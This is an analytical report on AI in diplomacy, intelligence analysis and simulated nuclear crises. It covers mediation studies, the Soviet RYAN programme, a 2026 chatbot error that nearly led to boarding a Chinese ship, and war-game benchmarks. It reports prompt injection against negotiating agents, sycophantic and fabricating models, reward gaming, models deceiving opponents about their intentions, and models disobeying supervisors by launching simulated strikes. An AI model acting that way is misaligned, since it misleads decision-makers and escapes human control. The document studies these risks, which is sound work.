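The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

The 56 per cent preference for the machine's statements is modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants who could earn a bonus for writing well, so the experiment did not compare the machine with an experienced diplomat. The language model was also far weaker than those available in 2026. A newer one would probably write better statements, but the experiment's larger limits for diplomacy have little to do with writing.

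*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024, during the fighting in Gaza. About 138 people took part, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. Language models helped turn their contributions into joint statements, and the organisers looked for statements that both sides supported. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each statement in the final set.

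The process worked even during a war, which is impressive. But the participants were already working for peace, and their statements included demands on world leaders rather than promises to give up land or weapons. The study also had no comparison group that wrote statements without AI.

Negotiations in which each side has something to lose look different. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did well on every main measure, including how often they reached a deal, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants tried prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message to take over the program that reads it. A rival's intelligence service would try this on a diplomatic system.

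In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real possessions on behalf of 69 employees, and they made 186 deals. People with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Two rival governments would foresee this risk, and neither would let its own model negotiate over missiles against a better one.

### What governments would do with a mediator

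The British participants had little reason to lie to the Habermas Machine, but a government in a territorial dispute has strong reason to exaggerate what it needs and hide what it would accept. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no general solution. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and it is uncertain whether a deal is possible, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A cleverer mediator therefore cannot get round the problem.

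Rivals also have to believe the mediator. Kydd, whose theory of reassurance relies on costly signals, examined this problem in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). A mediator that cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because this might frighten both into concessions. Each side can work this out and ignore the warning. Kydd concluded that when a mediator advises restraint, a government will believe it only if the mediator is on that government's side.

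An AI system trained to produce agreement resembles Kydd's mediator who only wants peace. By the same reasoning, Beijing and Washington would each be more likely to believe advice to accept a compromise if it came from their own country's system. Each government could run its own system on the same draft, and the two could then compare the passages that raised concerns. This would also avoid giving both sides' secret limits to a single system, which would be a very valuable target for spies.

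Governments also have to win support for an agreement at home, where a sentence that satisfies the rival may look like surrender. AI could help diplomats find wording that both publics would tolerate, like the two versions of "very sorry" used in 2001. But Jimmy Carter could offer more than wording at Camp David. The United States backed the peace with billions of dollars in aid to Egypt and Israel, which a drafting program cannot provide.

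## How AI in intelligence analysis can produce false alarms

Governments usually hear from their own intelligence analysts before they write to a rival or consider a compromise. If the analysts wrongly report that an attack is coming, even a clear and honest message from the rival may look like deception. Analysts raised false alarms long before they had computers, but a computer can make a false alarm look like an objective measurement. This happened with a Soviet program in the early 1980s and, in a different way, with an American chatbot in 2026.

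### A score for the danger of war

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model it called VRYAN to track the balance of power with the United States. The name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and historians usually call the whole programme RYAN. Much of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

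The model went into use in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated the data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The program gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

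| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, but the KGB used it to judge American intentions, because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. An economic boom that increased American power by a third would lower a Soviet score of 60 to 45, even if nobody in Washington had thought of attacking.

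One partly blacked-out passage of the review mentions a Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. However, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could not tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence that it had based plans on the score. The board suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all had trained as engineers. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, was less impressed. He remarked that Soviet computer projects tended not to get implemented, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

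### Asking for signs of war

RYAN also relied on people. In May 1981 Soviet leaders told senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. By mid-1981, KGB stations around the world had orders to look for preparations for a first strike. The station in the United States had to set up a large new unit to handle the work.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions, which listed signs to watch for, including lights on late in government buildings, blood drives and unusual movements of officials' cars. Moscow treated the resulting reports as confirmation that an attack was coming, though Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues didn't believe this and reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them.

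Suppose 50 stations each watch 20 signs, and each sign has a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in any month for some innocent reason. The stations will notice about 50 unusual signs a month. If they report only those, Moscow gets about 50 warnings and never hears about the 950 or so signs that looked normal.

The United States unintentionally made this worse. The FBI told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that American agencies had sometimes used double agents to pass military material that could suggest plans for a first strike. According to Jones and colleagues, the KGB also fed indicators from its agents abroad into the computer model. A low score and an alarming report from London could therefore seem to confirm each other even though the report had contributed to the score.

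### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Earlier that autumn, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

The Soviet military grounded most of its aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat. It also flew some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to raise the alert level in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this choice was right but lucky, because nobody had told officers like Perroots that Moscow might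 really fear an attack.

The board had "little doubt" that the Able Archer exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or hit back if NATO used the exercise as cover for an attack. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc, the historian Simon Miles rejects the idea that war was near. He argues that Soviet and allied intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise. He also points out that RYAN was still under development in 1983, so it could hardly have brought the world close to war. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming.

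The board had American intelligence files that Miles could not see, while Miles had Eastern European records that were still closed in 1990. Neither had a full record of what Soviet leaders thought that week. The National Security Archive (2018) calls the lack of Soviet primary sources a key problem for historians. It cites a warning by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, that NATO's exercises were getting harder to tell from a real deployment. Ustinov may have meant it, but the warning was also useful propaganda against NATO's new missiles.

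Soviet leaders most likely feared they were falling behind and took precautions, without expecting an attack that week. RYAN probably made them more pessimistic, but there is little evidence that it nearly started a war.

American analysts made the opposite mistake in May 1984, when they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The CIA director, William Casey, took the fear more seriously because the Soviet preparations required much greater sacrifices than propaganda alone would have. The Soviet Union had stopped lending soldiers for the harvest and had switched tractor factories to making tanks.

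### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the American case. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how a chatbot's mistake nearly led the US to intercept a Chinese ship. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Military aircraft were already in the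 air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

This account rests on four anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is unclear which chatbot the analyst used, how they worded the question, and whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread a real document. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

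People have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier, particularly if someone on the ship had resisted. Still, the affair suggests that a diplomatic crisis was much more likely than a war.

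No public information connects the 2026 incident to the AI channel that the United States and China agreed to set up later that September. The channel might not cover such a case, since the two governments have not defined what counts as an AI incident. To report it through the channel, Washington would also have to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Those errors are not public, so nobody outside the government can compare the chatbots' error rate with human analysts'.

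### Why people accept the machine's answer

One reason is automation bias, which Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, but this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and their answers did not affect any real aircraft.

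The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov behaved much like the most knowledgeable group. He was on duty on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov was an engineer who knew that the system had flaws, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

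Expertise does not always protect people from bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, a chatbot's advice on six written cases. Half the doctors received sound advice, while the other half received advice into which the researchers had put errors on three of the cases. The doctors given the faulty advice scored about 73 per cent for accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the rest. They could have ignored the advice and relied on their medical knowledge, but an analyst assessing a foreign ship's cargo usually has less to check an AI's answer against.

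### Agreement and invention

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that they praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. This happens partly because people who rate answers during training sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Developers have worked on the problem since then, but in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

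An analyst who asks a chatbot whether a manifest could be hiding nuclear components has already suggested an answer. Many industrial parts, such as pumps, valves and strong metal tubes, have both nuclear and ordinary uses, so the chatbot can easily build a plausible case. Moscow's orders to its KGB stations had a similar effect, though a KGB officer could privately know his report was nonsense. There is no public evidence that a chatbot agreeing with an analyst's suggestion caused the error over the ship.

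A model can also make things up. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes fabricated facts and citations in conversations typical of real use, even though its written reasoning contradicted them. Newer models fabricate less, but training can still reward work that only looks right. CNAS describes a robot arm that was trained to grasp objects using the approval of people watching through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Similarly, a model trained on readers' ratings of its analysis may learn to write intelligence reports that look rigorous, with confident wording and neat references that don't support the conclusion.

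### One source that looks like several

Readers trust a claim more when several reports repeat it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship is carrying illegal parts, and a report of such parts is three times as likely if they are on board as if they are not. One report raises the chance to 25 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to 75 per cent. But if all three come from the same intercepted message, the chance is still 25 per cent.

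Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. AI could make it harder to notice when several reports repeat a single source. One system might summarise an intercept, and another might later combine that summary with a news story based on the same leak. Because each system rewrites the text, the reports would no longer share the phrases that reveal their common origin.

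A false alarm can also create real evidence of a threat. When American aircraft took off because of the mistaken report, anyone watching would have seen genuine preparations for an operation. Chinese analysts who then reported a threat to Chinese shipping would have been right. If China had sent a warship to protect the freighter, the freighter's cargo would have looked more important to the Americans.

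The US and Chinese militaries are both bringing AI into intelligence analysis. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes how US Marines in the Pacific used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and look for local threats. Recorded Future (2025) found Chinese military patent applications for similar tools, including one for a language model trained on sources ranging from satellite images to reports from spies.

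### What happens to the time AI saves

AI can shorten the time between collecting information and acting on it. Suppose a commander has eight hours to decide, and AI cuts the analysis from six hours to one. Analysts could use the extra five hours to check the result, but the commander could also act five hours earlier. American officials disagree about how to use the time saved. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who wants AI to speed up strikes, while officials at Special Operations Command described AI as a way to give troops more time.

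A cargo ship covers less than 30 kilometres in an hour, so there was time to check the report about its cargo. Missiles leave much less time for checking. After NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners probably expected about eight minutes' warning of a strike on Moscow. By American figures, the missiles could not reach Moscow from there, but the Warsaw Pact had overestimated their range.

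Too many false alarms can also make leaders ignore a true one. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said that AI-assisted intelligence allowed missions that would have been impossible years ago. He also warned that hostile actors using simple AI tools were making leaders doubt digital information (Defense One, 2026). As forged media becomes more common, analysts have to check everything else more carefully.

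### Using AI to question the analysts

AI could also help with the kind of mistake American analysts made in 1984. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that analysts set out several explanations for a rival's behaviour and weigh both how likely each one was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda, fighting among themselves or preparing for an attack they really expected.

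Suppose an analyst put the chance of real fear at only 20 per cent, but thought that wrongly dismissing it would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda. The expected harm would be 0.2 × 50, or 10, from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, from ignoring the propaganda. The less likely explanation would therefore deserve more attention, which in this case would have meant a cautious exercise rather than a higher alert.

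A language model can draft a list of alternative explanations in seconds, but a list may not be enough. Both American estimates in 1984 contained alternative explanations, and the analysts explained away whatever didn't fit their preferred one. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues tested a standard method for comparing explanations on 50 intelligence analysts, and those who used it were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Software can easily correct analysts' probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent and then average them, two steps that together cut errors in the study by 61 per cent.

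The evidence is better for AI that presents people with arguments or advice. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read. When two AI models argued for opposite answers and quoted the text, the human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the models' help. In another study that year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people's forecasts were at least 24 per cent more accurate with help from a strong language model than with help from a weaker one. The strong model helped even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident.

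AI can check sources too. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that split long answers into separate facts and searched the web for each one. It agreed with human checkers 72 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the system was right in 76. A similar program could compare every sentence of an intelligence report with the intercepts and documents it is based on.

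In all these experiments, researchers could look up the answers to the questions, and nobody was trying to deceive the system. A rival's intentions are harder to establish, and the rival may plant false documents. AI is therefore more likely to catch an unsupported claim about a ship's cargo than to settle whether Soviet leaders were really afraid.

### Working practices that prevent false alarms

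The same chatbot can mislead an analyst or correct one, depending largely on how people use it. Officials stopped the boarding by going back to the underlying intelligence, but aircraft were already in the air. Someone other than a report's author should check the underlying intelligence before the report can set off a military operation. According to Schuler, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

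Anyone checking an intelligence report needs to know which parts came from AI. The report could mark those passages and link each claim to the original document or intercept. It should also give the number of original sources, so that readers don't mistake three summaries of one message for three pieces of evidence. If a second model checks the first model's work, it should start from the original material, since a summary may already contain errors.

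Analysts can reduce a model's tendency to agree with them by asking what a cargo is without mentioning their suspicion, then asking for the strongest case that it is harmless. Writing down a judgment before seeing the model's answer also helps. People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment still changed their minds after doing this, but a written first answer at least lets a supervisor ask what new evidence led the analyst to change it.

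RYAN's problem began with Moscow's orders to its stations. If Moscow had required them to report ordinary months as well as strange ones, it could have seen that lights on late at night were common in London. It could also have rewarded officers for disproving a warning. An AI system that monitors a rival needs a record of ordinary periods as well as strange ones, including how often it found nothing and how many of its past alarms were false.

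No such routine can make frightened leaders accept a reassuring report. Soviet leaders had spies in the West who could have told them that no attack was coming, but they had built RYAN on the assumption that one might be coming.

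## How language models behave in simulated crises

The KGB's RYAN program gave Soviet leaders a score, but a language model can also recommend what to do. When a rival cancels an exercise, a president might ask a model whether to respond in kind or press harder. If the model usually treated restraint as weakness, its advice could undo the reassurance even if satellite monitoring, diplomacy and analysis had all worked well. Researchers have studied this mostly by having models run simulated countries in war games.

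### Two experiments from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The copies exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the game with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some games began after one country had invaded or hacked another, and others began without a conflict.

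All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even without an initial conflict. The imaginary countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The researchers had also described some of the countries as wanting to change the world order, so their neighbours had some reason to arm.

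*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 human participants, who had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, formed 48 teams that advised the American president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in the same game.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more likely than people to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon for targeting.

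Halfway through, an American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The researchers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. This information changed the choices of the human teams and of all three models. The models could respond to a rival's intentions when a briefing stated them, but in a real crisis nobody would know those intentions for certain.

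### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

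The models chose from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, which Payne adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and nuclear threats to the destruction of the enemy's cities. Each action had a numerical value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

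In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher. Some actions above that level are threats rather than strikes, so a smaller share of games may have included a nuclear explosion. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same figure for nuclear threats.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulated accidents and could randomly raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this result. Accidents in Payne's game could only escalate the conflict, but real accidents can also stop a missile from launching.

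No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to the start line, made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Nuclear threats and strikes led opponents to choose a lower level of action on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

### How the models judged honesty and restraint

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
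| **Actions close to its announced intention** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Opponents' ratings of its short-term honesty that were "highly credible"** | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| **Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Wins against other models without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

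Opponents correctly trusted Gemini least, but they trusted Claude too much. At low levels of conflict, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see its recent record, yet they rated it highly credible about as often as they did GPT-5.2. As in Kydd's model, promises kept at low stakes were poor evidence of what a player would do at high stakes.

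In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and practised it. Its opponents believed it and pushed harder, and it lost all of those games against another model. Payne also quotes a model planning to exploit a possible misreading by the other side: "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit."

Treating restraint as weakness could also lose a model the game. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude concluded that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack and won.

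A few games went differently. In one, the briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack, but Claude began by returning its forces to the start line because the intelligence was uncertain. It later wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive", the error that the spiral model describes. Gemini de-escalated in response to this patience. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

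### What the games rewarded

The rules of Payne's game penalized restraint. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values. If one side launched a ground offensive (70) and the other returned to the start line (0), the gap was 70. A symbolic concession (−5) would have widened it to 75. A large enough lead in territory won the game. The rules counted territory and damage to military forces, but not civilian deaths.

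The briefings also discouraged concessions. One told the models that backing down would make allies defect, and the briefing about an imminent attack stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Unlike in a Stag Hunt, each side gained most by pressing a rival that held back, so the payoffs did not fit a security seeker. The models' refusal to concede therefore shows little about how they would advise a government that only wanted to be safe.

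*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this possibility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

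League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list, which might explain why the first two versions stayed peaceful when Payne's games did not. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the list. If the goal matters more, a leader who asks how to win a crisis will get more dangerous advice than one who asks how to stay safe.

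Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the texts models learn from affect how they behave in simulated crises. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents may learn only the exaggerated position.

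A simulation's rules and the models' training can both affect the result. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini behaved very differently under the same rules, so the models' own tendencies must explain part of the result.

### Whether messages calm the models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined reassurance more directly. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Chupilkin ran 80 games without communication and 80 in which the players could send each other messages, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. War broke out in 65 per cent of the games without messages and 42.5 per cent of those with them.

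The messages themselves probably did little to reduce attacks. Of the 34 wars in the games with messages, 33 began in the first round, before either player had read anything from the other. Among the games that got through the first round without war, one of the 29 without messages later ended in war, as did one of the 47 with messages. The prospect of exchanging messages apparently made the models attack less. Some of their reasoning supports this, since it was about signalling peaceful intentions and building trust.

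Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but the players ranked a one-sided attack above mutual restraint, as greedy states do. Even so, Claude Sonnet never started a war in the two-player games of unknown length, with or without messages. When Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, including Sonnet's. The models reasoned that an attack would be advantageous in the last round, so the other side would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first.

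Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had more extreme stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But real crises often involve ultimatums, and a model that looks cautious in ordinary tests may become less cautious when a leader tells it time is running out.

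### Differences between models, countries and languages

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Chinese models. All of these are older than the strongest models available by late 2026.

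In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. These results are very different from Payne's, partly because the models here answered single questions and had no opponent to beat. They recommended nuclear threats more often. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain this difference.

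Changing the country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than most other changes to the question. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war, and in a small follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge never to use them first.

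An earlier CSIS test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), covered seven older models and a wider range of foreign policy. Those models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. A government therefore cannot assume that a bias found in one model or on one subject will appear in another.

Models could also give a different answer when asked the same question again. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the time they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two officials who each ask once will get conflicting advice 32 per cent of the time.

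Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a country should cooperate with arms control agreements, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. GLM and Gemini answered no about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers let the models reject both options in a small follow-up test, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Most real arms control is also conditional, so the yes-or-no answers probably make the models look less cooperative than they are.

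The language of the conversation can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. When the country it advised was already winning, the figures were 40 per cent and zero.

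To find the cause, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. When the question was in English, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time if it reasoned in English and 37 per cent if it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included moral consequences and millions of deaths, which were not in the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have influenced the models, but cannot check this without access to their training data.

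Changing the language did not make every model less likely to launch. GPT-5.2 and four others launched in most runs whatever the language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched more often in French than in English when it was already winning. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, the languages American officials would most want to know about.

### Advice without control

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of this decision, according to Jensen and colleagues. Biden and Xi made one such promise in their 2024 statement. Payne acknowledged to Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

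Payne replies that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. A president usually chooses from options that someone else has prepared. If a model drafts the list and includes a nuclear threat but not a mutual withdrawal, the president may never consider withdrawing. Automation bias makes this more likely, especially when officials are short of time.

Human control can also fail if a model acts on its own. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor by launching simulated nuclear strikes. A government can prevent this by not connecting models to weapons. Bad advice is harder to prevent, because officials want the model to influence their thinking.

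Nobody knows how large this influence would be. In these games the models' choices either took effect directly or were only recorded, so the results do not show how often a human leader would have followed the advice. A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with different advice. It would also vary whether the rival was frightened or greedy, to see whether the model helped the officials tell which.

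### Playing the rival's leaders

Panda and Reddie think models could be more useful as assistants to human players, helping them think through how an adversary might respond. Before a naval exercise, for example, American officials could describe the plan to a model playing the Chinese military leadership and ask how it would look from Beijing. If the model's output suggested that the exercise resembled preparations for a blockade, the officials could change the route or announce the exercise earlier.

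In the survey experiments on perspective-taking, asking people to imagine the other side's view sometimes made them more hostile. A model that played the rival reasonably well could help by presenting officials with an objection they had not thought of.

The evidence on how language models behave in simulated crises is discouraging. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played countries and organisations in four training exercises, including one on Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

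A model that can't predict what students will do after one round of events is unlikely to predict a foreign government well, although students are not heads of state and a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

The models' tone also varied with the exercise. Solopova and colleagues found that their models mostly justified choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning, while Payne's models wrote constantly about resolve and dominance. A simulated rival could therefore be too gentle in one exercise and too warlike in another.

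When Lamparth and colleagues told language models that all the simulated players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated team members also agreed with each other too readily. Those models are now old, but anyone who wants a newer one to imitate a particular leader should first check that changing the leader's description changes the answers.

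Researchers can test a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what leaders did in historical crises, but the model's training data also describes those decisions. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that correctly predicts Khrushchev's choices in the Cuban missile crisis may likewise be reproducing them from its training data.

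Governments could instead test a simulated rival on new events. Before each exercise, patrol or round of sanctions, officials could record forecasts of the rival's behavior from the model and from their own regional specialists, then compare both with what happened. These events happen often enough that officials could build up a record within a few years. They would still learn little about how a leader would behave when close to nuclear war, because there are almost no cases to compare.

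An inaccurate simulation of a rival can still be useful if officials treat its answers as possibilities rather than forecasts. They could ask several models to play the same leadership, first as a government that fears attack and then as one that wants territory. If only the version that wants territory rejects an offer of mutual withdrawal, making that offer to the real rival could help officials judge which motive it has.
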